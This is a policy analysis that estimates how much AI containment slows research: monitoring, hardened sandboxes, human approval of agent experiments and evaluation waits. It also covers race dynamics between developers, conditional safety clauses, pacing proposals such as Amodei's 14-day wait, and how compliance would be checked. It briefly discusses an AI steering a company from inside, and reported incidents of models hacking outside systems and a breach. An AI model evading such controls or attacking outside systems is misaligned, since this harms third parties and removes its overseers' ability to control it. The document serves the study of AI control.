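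*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes specific limits. One would let companies automate AI research only with older models, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months ago. Another would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety work whose code and results they publish. If both percentages refer to a company's total computing power, at most 5% would remain for everything else. These are proposals rather than estimates, but the nine-month rule limits access to models, as ordinary containment does, so their effects can be compared.

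### From slower agents to slower progress

If containment makes agents work half as fast, progress falls by less than half, because it also depends on computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a way to estimate the loss, using a measure called "serial labor acceleration". AI provides an acceleration of 4 if a company's staff would have to work four times as fast without AI to be as productive as they are with it.

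The post guesses that progress on algorithms is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is serial labour speed and C is experiment compute. It attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which faster labour doesn't affect. With experiment compute and the growth of training runs unchanged, the overall pace is:

P = ⅔ × L^0.55 + ⅓

Making labour four times as fast makes progress about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the speed of progress requires labour about 5.3 times as fast, or about 8 times as fast under the post's interpretation of the AI Futures Model.

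The simplest way to estimate the slowdown from containment using these figures is to assume a power law, P = L^a, where P is progress and L is labour speed. If progress doubles when labour is 5 times as fast, a is ln 2 / ln 5, or 0.43. Halving labour speed then multiplies progress by 0.5^0.43, or 0.74.

| Labour speed needed to double progress | Exponent a | Loss of progress if labour speed halves |
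|---|---|---|
| 5 times (Redwood Research's guess) | 0.43 | 26% |
| 8 times (its reading of the AI Futures Model) | 0.33 | 21% |
| 40 times (one reading of Anthropic's estimate) | 0.19 | 12% |

The last row comes from Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, which reported a fourfold productivity gain and estimated that doubling progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold. Anthropic didn't define productivity precisely, so the gain may not be in serial labour speed. Redwood Research doubts that it is, and thinks that labour 40 times as fast would far more than double progress.

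The power law is an assumption, and even Redwood Research's own formula doesn't follow one. In that formula, halving labour speed slows progress by 21% at a company with no AI help and by 26% at one where AI has doubled progress. The loss approaches 32% as labour gets faster, because better algorithms then account for nearly all progress. A severe compute bottleneck would instead make the loss shrink as labour gets faster. Using the same percentage for a company whose research is much faster than today's could therefore underestimate or overestimate the slowdown.

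The exponent of 0.55 is also uncertain. The post gives 0.3 and 0.7 as somewhat plausible values, and with those, labour would have to be 21 or 3.7 times as fast, respectively, to double the speed of progress. The post's guess is that labour at Anthropic was only about 1.55 times as fast in the spring, which would make progress about 1.2 times as fast. The research speed-up of 1.7 calculated from METR's October findings would require labour to be about 3.7 times as fast. Measuring both labour speed and progress at the same company would test the formula, but METR's published findings cover progress much better than labour speed.

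### Three illustrative cases

The three cases below illustrate how the delays combine. They are not forecasts, and their inputs are either invented or rounded from figures for individual controls.

| | Light | Moderate | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, as a share of research compute | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extra time per turn from hardened sandboxes | None | 2% | 2% |
| Human approval | None | 8 hours, every fifth experiment | 8 hours, every experiment |
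| Tests before agents can use a new model | None | 3 days | 14 days |

Each case has two versions. Without containment, AI would make research 2 times as fast in the first and 10 times as fast in the second. Anthropic is probably close to the first, since its estimated speed-up of 1.7 already includes the effects of its controls. In the second, ten years of progress would take one year. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* considers this kind of acceleration, in which years of progress take months or less.

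At a speed-up of 2, one turn of the research loop takes 24 hours without containment, and a new model is ready every 73 days, close to the 75 days between OpenAI's last two major releases. At a speed-up of 10, these times fall to 4.8 hours and 14.6 days. Each new model makes research 20% faster, and agents keep using the old one while the new one is being tested. By the formula for an evaluation gate, the tests delay research by a sixth of their length.

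The cases treat a longer turn as an equal loss of labour speed and use the exponent of 0.43. For monitoring, they assume that progress varies with the square root of research compute, which is close to Parrack's estimate that a US company with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese rival might do research 1.9 times as fast.

In the strict case at a speed-up of 2, the sandbox and the approval lengthen each turn from 24 hours to 32.5. Labour speed falls to 74% of its previous level, which reduces the rate of progress to 88%, and monitoring reduces it further to 86%. A new model that would have taken 73 days now takes 85, and the tests add another 2.3 days. Progress is therefore 17% slower, and after a year the company is where it could have been two months earlier.

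The general formula is:

Months lost per year = 12 × [1 − G / (G/F + T)]

G is the number of days there would be between models without containment, F is the fraction of research speed left after waiting and monitoring, and T is the delay in days from testing each model.

| Case | Months lost per year at a speed-up of 2 | Months lost per year at a speed-up of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.3 | 0.3 |
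| Moderate | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Strict | 2.0 | 5.1 |

Light containment slows research by the same proportion at both speeds because monitoring takes a constant share of computing power. Moderate and strict containment slow research more when it is faster, because approvals and tests don't get shorter. Strict containment at a speed-up of 2 slows research about as much as moderate containment at 10, since the average approval wait is a third of a turn in both.

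Each lost month also represents more progress when research is faster. At a speed-up of 10, the strict case loses progress each calendar year that would take more than four years without AI. But under these assumptions, even with a person approving every experiment, the company still progresses 5.8 times as fast as it would without AI, much faster than any company's measured pace today.

The nine-month rule would slow research more. If a new model came out every 73 days and each brought a 20% gain, agents restricted to nine-month-old models would be 3.75 generations behind and would do research at about half speed. At a speed-up of 2, research would lose six months a year, three times as much as in the strict case.

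The totals exclude halts, failed tests and the work of rebuilding research environments. One complete two-week halt a year would add at most half a month to each total. The totals are also based on a speed-up that stays fixed for a year, but slower progress this year would mean less capable agents next year, so the gap would widen.

### Which assumption matters most

The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time in the strict case at a speed-up of 10, where the original loss was 5.1 months a year.

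| Assumption | Lower-cost value | Months lost | Higher-cost value | Months lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for each approval | 2 hours | 3.2 | 24 hours | 7.0 |
| Length of a turn without containment | 24 hours | 3.0 | 2.4 hours | 6.3 |
| Tests of each new model | 1 day | 4.4 | 14 days, with all research stopped | 7.3 |
| Exponent for labour speed | 0.3 | 4.2 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Monitoring | None | 4.9 | 20% of research compute | 5.6 |

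The wait for approval affects the result most. A wait of 2 hours is realistic for a review desk with plenty of spare capacity, and 24 hours for one where requests wait until the next day. At a speed-up of 2, going from the shorter wait to the longer one raises the loss from 1.1 months to 3.6. How often people must approve experiments matters as much as how long they take. If only one experiment in twenty needed approval and the wait stayed at the original 8 hours, the strict case at a speed-up of 10 would lose 2.2 months a year, more than half of that from the two-week tests.

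The length of a turn matters almost as much, and nobody outside the companies knows it. Research can speed up because agents choose better experiments or because each experiment gets shorter. The same wait adds proportionally more time in the second case, so two companies with the same rules and research speed-up could lose very different amounts of time.

The length of the tests affects the slowdown less than what agents can do during them. Shortening the tests from 14 days to one saves only 0.7 months a year, because agents can work with the previous model in the meantime. Stopping all research during the 14 days would add another 2.2 months to the slowdown.

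Treating a longer turn as slower labour is also a simplification. A company with many good ideas to test can start other experiments while one waits, so it may lose less time than the table shows. If every experiment depended on the one before, the correct exponent would be 1 and the company would lose more time, 7.9 months a year in the strict case.

### The changing need for safety work

All these calculations hold the controls constant while AI improves, but the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that the amount of safety work required will change. He calls the amount developers must invest in safety to stay safe at a given level of capability the "safety tax", and he expects it to start low, peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, and then fall.

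He expects a low tax at first because an AI about as capable as a person would have few ways to cause an existential catastrophe. It would struggle to gain power of its own or run a leading AI laboratory in secret. It could try to steer a company from the inside, but the company would be watching for this and could shut it down.

Containment adds more time as systems become capable enough to overcome those obstacles before anyone has reliable ways to make them safe. In this period, AI may also automate capabilities work much faster than safety work. Researchers can often measure capabilities with a simple score, which makes it easier to train AI to improve them, but judging safety work may require understanding that AI acquires later.

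Cotton-Barratt thinks that by the time AI is strongly superintelligent, earlier systems will probably have worked out much of the theory of how to supervise more capable ones. Developers might then be able to build systems that reason safely by design and need little oversight. He is not very confident in this account, and the predicted fall depends on the difficult middle period going well enough for earlier systems to do that research.

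Cotton-Barratt's safety tax covers research on how to make AI safe as well as containment, but only for existential risks. The Hugging Face breach showed that companies already have reasons to contain agents that pose no such risk. The need for containment therefore probably starts well above zero, even if the safety tax is still low.

Practical considerations also suggest that containment will take more time as AI improves. The *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that AI progress could outpace the ability to measure capabilities, assess risks and test safeguards. Companies might then need longer tests while having less time between models. In *AI 2027*, people need several days to check what an advanced agent does in one. If each day's work took three days to check and the agent had to wait, it would work at a quarter of its normal speed. With an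 exponent of 0.43, progress would be 45% slower.

A percentage measured today could therefore greatly underestimate the total delay. Suppose that, without containment, AI would take 12 months to reach the dangerous middle period, 6 months to get through it and 2 months to go well beyond it, for a total of 20. Suppose also that a company uses light containment in the first period, strict in the second and moderate in the third, and loses progress at the rates calculated above (with a speed-up of 2 in the first period and 10 in the others). The three periods then take 12.3, 10.4 and 2.4 months, so containment adds about five months. Someone who measured the 2.5% loss in the first period and applied it to all 20 months would predict a delay of only about two weeks.

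The delay in the middle period depends partly on how quickly AI learns to do safety work. If the company kept the two-week tests but could trust AI reviewers to decide each approval in five minutes, the middle period would take 7.2 months instead of 10.4. Containment would then add about two months in total instead of five. But if AI automated capabilities research before safety work, the company would have to choose between waiting for human reviewers and relying on AI reviewers it had little reason to trust.

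## Why companies are tempted to skip controls

The estimates so far are for a company working alone. A control that takes two months matters much more to a company with a rival three months behind than to one with no rival within a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that leading US developers are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

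### When skipping a control pays

A company that considers only its own profits skips a control when arriving d months earlier is worth more to it than the failures the control would prevent:

V × [W(0) − W(d)] + c > (q₁ − q₀) × F

V is how much more the company earns by arriving first rather than second. W(d) is its chance of arriving first if the control delays it by d months, and c is the control's other costs, such as processors and lost sales. The chance of a serious failure is q₁ without the control and q₀ with it, and F is what such a failure would cost the company.

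Suppose a company leads its only rival by about three months but can't measure the lead exactly, so anything from one month to five is equally likely. Arriving first is worth $10 billion, a failure would cost $20 billion, and the control cuts the chance of failure from 10% to 4%. (These figures are invented, and c is zero.) The control saves the company $1.2 billion on average. If it takes less than a month, it doesn't reduce the company's chance of arriving first, because the rival is at least a month behind. Each month after the first lowers that chance by 25 percentage points, an average loss of $2.5 billion.

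A company with no lead has less room for the delay that controls add. If its rival could be anywhere from two months behind to two months ahead, even one day of delay lowers the company's chance of being ahead.

| Delay from the control | Average loss with a three-month lead | Average loss with a level rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | None | $2.5 billion |
| 6 weeks | $0.95 billion | $3.5 billion |
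| 2 months | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |

If the saving is $1.2 billion, the company in the lead should accept a delay of up to about 45 days, while a company level with its rival should accept only up to about 15 days.

A failure may also harm people outside the company. If it did $180 billion of damage to them, the control would prevent $12 billion of expected harm, more than the whole value of arriving first. The company would still weigh its loss against $1.2 billion unless a court or regulator made it pay for the rest.

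Two evenly matched companies can both end up worse off by following this reasoning. If both accept the two-month control, each has an even chance of arriving first. If only one skips it, that company is certain to arrive first, which gains it $5 billion but adds $1.2 billion in expected losses from failures. Its rival can make the same calculation, and if both skip the control, their chances are even again and each is $1.2 billion worse off than if both had accepted it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI developers in July, when many of them thought a slowdown might soon be necessary but that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone".

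### Faster research and shared delays

A pause loses more progress when research is faster, so it also uses up more of a company's lead. The next table measures progress in months of research without AI help and assumes both companies work at the same speed.

| Research speed-up | Progress forgone in a one-month pause | Time a rival needs to close a three-month gap in progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 month | 3 months |
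| 1.7 | 1.7 months | 1.8 months |
| 10 | 10 months | 9 days |

At a speed-up of 10, a company that starts the pause three months of progress ahead ends it seven months behind. But if the leader's agents are better than its rival's, its lead could grow and leave room for longer pauses.

If both companies stop for the same month, the gap between them stays the same, however fast they work. A leader due to finish in month 12 finishes in month 13, and a rival due in month 15 finishes in month 16. In the formula, the chance of finishing first no longer depends on the control, so only its other drawbacks count against it. A company might therefore refuse to adopt a control alone but welcome a law that imposed it on everyone.

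When two companies follow the same rule, the one that has made the bigger advance can lose more time. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. By the formula for an evaluation gate, this delays research by 2.3 days if the new model makes research 20% faster and by seven days if it doubles the pace.

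Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. A 90-day wait would be longer than the 75 days between OpenAI's last two major releases, so at that pace, agents working on capabilities would never have the company's newest model.

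### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford, 2013) models how rivalry affects safety when several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

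A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The parameter e, for enmity, is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the outcome depends on Δ, the leader's margin over the team in second place. When the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. It then receives almost s − Δ instead of (1 − e)s, so cutting safety pays whenever es is greater than Δ. The most safety the leader can afford without losing its place is therefore:

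s = Δ/e

The leader chooses a safety level equal to its margin, Δ, divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. With a margin of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), the safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Doubling the margin or halving the enmity cuts that chance to 40%.

If no team knows its own capability or any other team's, and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ, each of n teams chooses a safety level of s = μ/(ne), again up to a maximum of 1. A larger μ makes the race safer because skill matters more relative to risk-taking. With μ and e both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. For two teams that know each other's capabilities, it averages 67%. Knowing capabilities makes this race more dangerous because a leader who sees that its rival is close could lose its lead by choosing a high level of safety.

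The model describes a single race with one winner. Real developers release new AI systems every few months and can earn a lot in second place, so they gain less by cutting safety to get ahead. They also compete repeatedly, so each can respond to what the other did last time. Finally, the model assumes a disaster is equally bad for every team, but a breach like the one at Hugging Face mostly hurts the company responsible, which gives that company an extra reason to be careful.

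The model's assumption that safety always slows a team down is also doubtful, since a control that prevents a two-week halt may save time overall. But the model could be too optimistic in assuming that all teams agree on how risky a given level of safety is. If they disagreed, the team that most underestimated the danger would take the fewest precautions and be more likely to win.

### Splitting money between safety and performance

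In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager have each developer divide a budget between safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster, and performance, which improves its position against competitors, instead of choosing only a level of safety. They then calculate numerically how much each developer would spend if none could do better by changing its own plan.

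They find that when developers are alike, more expensive computing power makes the outcome safer only if performance grows faster with spending than safety does. Otherwise it makes a disaster more likely. Containment monitoring that uses 20% of a company's processors is similar to a rise in the price of computing. If safety work needs those processors as much as capabilities work does, the monitoring could leave the company doing less of both.

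Jensen and colleagues also found that subsidizing a developer usually reduces the risk if it is much more safety-conscious than its competitors, but often increases the risk if it is only somewhat more careful. The subsidized developer can spend some of the money on performance, and its competitors may respond by spending less on safety.

This model's main weakness is that nobody has measured the quantities it relies on, so it can identify possible effects but not their size in the real industry. It also treats safety and performance as separate products. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes them as closely intertwined. One example given is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Pachocki counts it as progress in alignment, but it also made models more useful. A company would have a commercial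 reason to do such work even in a close race.

### Rules that depend on rivals

Some companies' published policies make their safeguards depend on what competitors do. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind warns in its framework that whether it adopts its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

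Anthropic's safety policy had a similar clause by 2024. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a dangerous threshold without adequate ones, reasoning that it would then add little to the total risk. If it did, it would also have to acknowledge that risk and press the US government to act.

The reasoning behind these clauses is sound for a single company but becomes risky when several companies follow it. If five developers each lower their safeguards because the others' systems are already dangerous, each may be right that its own change adds little risk, but the combined increase could be large. A company could also start the decline in safeguards by wrongly believing that a competitor had gone ahead, although OpenAI's requirement for confirmation and a public announcement makes that less likely.

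Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless adequate safeguards were ready. Its new policy also separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. According to Time's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. That condition closely resembles the result in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows.

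Conduct inside companies fits the theory less clearly. Outside testers blamed competition when OpenAI cut their time from months to days. Companies have also handed much of their review of agents' work to AI. This saves time in a race, but a company with no rivals would probably have done some of it too, because people can't read everything the agents write. A New York Times investigation, summarised in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), provides stronger evidence. It found that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

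Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves itself because it considers this "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". But in the same essay, Pachocki says that greatly accelerating such research is not the right choice for researchers collectively.

### Why companies sometimes pause anyway

Companies nevertheless stopped or delayed important work several times in 2026. Most of the summer's pauses followed breaches, so they don't show how a company behaves before anything has gone wrong. Anthropic's delay to its next model is better evidence, because Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. A six-week delay uses up almost half of a three-month lead.

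According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its systems for detecting misuse improved. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from its main capabilities teams to security and alignment, and it was moving more than 100 others, including some of the most senior. Amodei called these steps experiments, so the company hasn't promised to repeat them.

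Anthropic was in a strong position when it took these pauses. In September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described the company as winning the race. The theory predicts that a leader will accept delays that a company behind it would refuse, so a long voluntary pause by a company in second or third place would be better evidence against the theory.

Another reason for restraint under the formula is that failures now do companies more harm. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped some of its most important training for two weeks, and a later incident led to a second halt. In November, California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. Sam Altman had already said in September that OpenAI would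 delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". A company can't know in advance that a failure will harm it this much, but it can now use a higher estimate than it would have in the spring.

Lawsuits could matter far more than fines. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million. According to Basu, OpenAI was reportedly seeking money in September at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, more than a million times that amount. If courts make a developer pay for the damage it does to others, F in the formula moves closer to the full harm. But a company can't pay out more than it is worth, so even under strict liability it would not count all the harm from the largest disasters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that liability is necessary but not sufficient.

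Controls can also be less of a burden on a company than they seem. When OpenAI restricted Astra, it used most of the freed processors to work on other models, which made c smaller. A company may also get useful work done during the delay. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, using its own models for much of the search. Some of those flaws could have led to a longer halt later.

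Investors didn't obviously punish Anthropic for the delay. Its shares had fallen below their $83 offering price the week before, but in early trading on the day of Amodei's announcement they were up about 8%, at $98.85. One morning's trading is weak evidence, because the price could have risen for other reasons and investors already knew that Anthropic presented itself as cautious.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also improve safety, and gives recruitment as an example. When a new employee has chosen Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This could work well for controls that are easy to copy. It is less likely to persuade a rival to accept a six-week delay, since the rival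 would lose ground to its competitors in return for attracting a few more staff.

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead by example, which encourages others to race too. Jensen and colleagues' results on subsidies support part of this objection. Whether a careful leader makes the race safer depends on how much more careful it is than the others.

### Proposals to share the delay

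If rivals are the main obstacle, companies need a way to slow down together. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith treats this kind of "capability restraint" as one of three factors in developing advanced AI safely, along with safety progress and risk evaluation. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.

In the first large public appeal of 2026, the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate pause. The letter had 1,134 signatures, including Amodei's, when it appeared on 28 July, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By the next day it had more than 1,200, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic,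 DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Dean W. Ball, one of the signatories, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace "still much faster than even today's rate", in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*.

In early September, the lawmakers behind what they called the three strongest state AI safety laws asked developers to agree immediately on a pacing framework. In their letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they said coordinated initiatives were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

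Pachocki's *An Alien Mind*, which followed on 6 September, argues that no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Pachocki wants companies' own safety policies to become mandatory "safety bars" that a developer must meet before it continues. Until those exist, Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common.

Six days later, Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks one or two extra years before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used them to improve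 alignment. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, but Amodei noted that some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally discourages rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

Altman responded within days that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of controls: companies monitor their models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee oversees the results. The accord creates no legal requirements,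 though Trump called it "morally binding". It calls for companies to adopt similar controls but not to wait for anything.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is weaker on controls but has more countries behind it. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

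Later in November, Amodei proposed laws that would impose delays directly, but only on companies at or near the frontier. The laws would include a waiting period and limits on training or deploying models whose capabilities had improved without matching gains in safety. Government or licensed testers could block a company's internal training as well as its releases.

### How anyone would check

If a company delays its work because its rivals have promised to delay theirs, it needs to know that they are keeping the promise.

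| Proposal | Who would check compliance |
|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nobody yet, because it sets no limit |
| *An Alien Mind* | Outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Outside evaluators working inside each company |
| White House accord | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| Paris Call | Outside testers, where appropriate |

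The evaluators in Amodei's plan resemble supervisors who work alongside a bank's own staff. They could check that a company observed a 14-day wait by looking at which model ran each job in its research clusters. Deciding what each job was for would be harder. Anthropic allows a new model to do safety and security work during the wait, and a better method of training a model to follow instructions could count as either safety or capabilities research. A company that classified its own work could therefore comply with the rule and lose very little time.

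Evaluators may also see information they can't share with a company's rivals. When METR assessed Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. An evaluator can still report whether a company kept a promise without revealing how its models work, so pacing agreements would probably depend on short public findings backed by private evidence.

The White House accord relies on outside auditors hired by the companies. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House group called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire theirs by 31 December. The auditors can determine whether a company's controls work, but not whether it is developing AI too quickly, because the accord doesn't specify a speed. Congress is considering three bills that would go further, each creating a regulator in the Commerce Department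 with the power to block dangerous models. That would make it hard for any one company to avoid a delay.

In November, Pachocki suggested a limit that wouldn't require anyone to classify research. It would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text and falls as prediction improves (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development*, 2026). Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had reached a safety milestone, such as a replacement for today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

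Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that the developers' scores aren't comparable. Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models each give a certain word a probability of 1 in 16. One treats the word as a single token and scores a perplexity of 16. The other splits it into two tokens, gives each a probability of 1 in 4, and scores 4. The second model looks much better, although both predicted the word equally well. Measuring prediction per character instead of per token would remove this difference, but developers would still have to use the same test text and make sure that no model had seen it in training.

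Publishing such scores helps competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's acknowledgement that the figures give them "a clearer picture of where we stand". *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that teams may also take less care when they know each other's capabilities. That result assumes the teams have no agreement. If they agree on a limit, the same information lets each team confirm that the others are respecting it.

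### Critics of pacing

A delay that everyone shares keeps the leader in front, so the leader has a commercial reason to propose it. Karpf points out that Anthropic was preparing its stock market listing when Amodei called for a slower pace, and argues that AI companies shouldn't be left to regulate themselves. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, regards warnings of existential risk as Anthropic's marketing and describes pacing the frontier as a moat, a barrier that protects the company's business.

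Some of Amodei's proposals don't fit that explanation well. Rules that apply only near the frontier would leave smaller competitors free to catch up, and a company that wanted to preserve its lead would not unilaterally give up six weeks of it. But Karpf's argument against self-regulation doesn't depend on Amodei's motives, and Amodei partly accepts that argument by asking for outside testers with the power to block training.

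Others think the proposed delays are far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the 14-day wait to slowing to 85 km/h when the driver needs to stop. If six more generations of Claude separated the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous capabilities, as Häggström supposes, the waits would total 84 days. If agents kept working with the previous model during each wait, the actual delay would be about 42 days if each new model doubled the pace of research, and 14 days if each raised it by 20%. Amodei calls the wait a first small step and says that Anthropic may lengthen it.

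The opposite worry is that the United States would slow down while China didn't. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, rejected Amodei's September proposals, according to Parekh, although Altman, Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft had supported them within hours. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, because it sells the chips that AI developers use. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that countries and companies will need powerful AI to defend themselves against other people's AI.

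Amodei also gives China as a reason not to stop development completely, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable". But he believes the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, especially with tighter controls on chip exports. He says its lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. One six-week delay by all the US companies would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that.

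Permanent controls could gradually use up the lead. In the earlier estimate, strict containment took two months a year when research ran at twice the normal speed and about five months when it ran at ten times. If Chinese companies added no controls and could otherwise keep up with US ones, a six-month lead would last three years at the lower speed and about 14 months at the higher one. Export controls could make the lead last longer by slowing Chinese research. Coordination with China, the last step in Amodei's plan, would again delay companies in both countries, but Amodei acknowledges that verifying an authoritarian government's compliance would be difficult.
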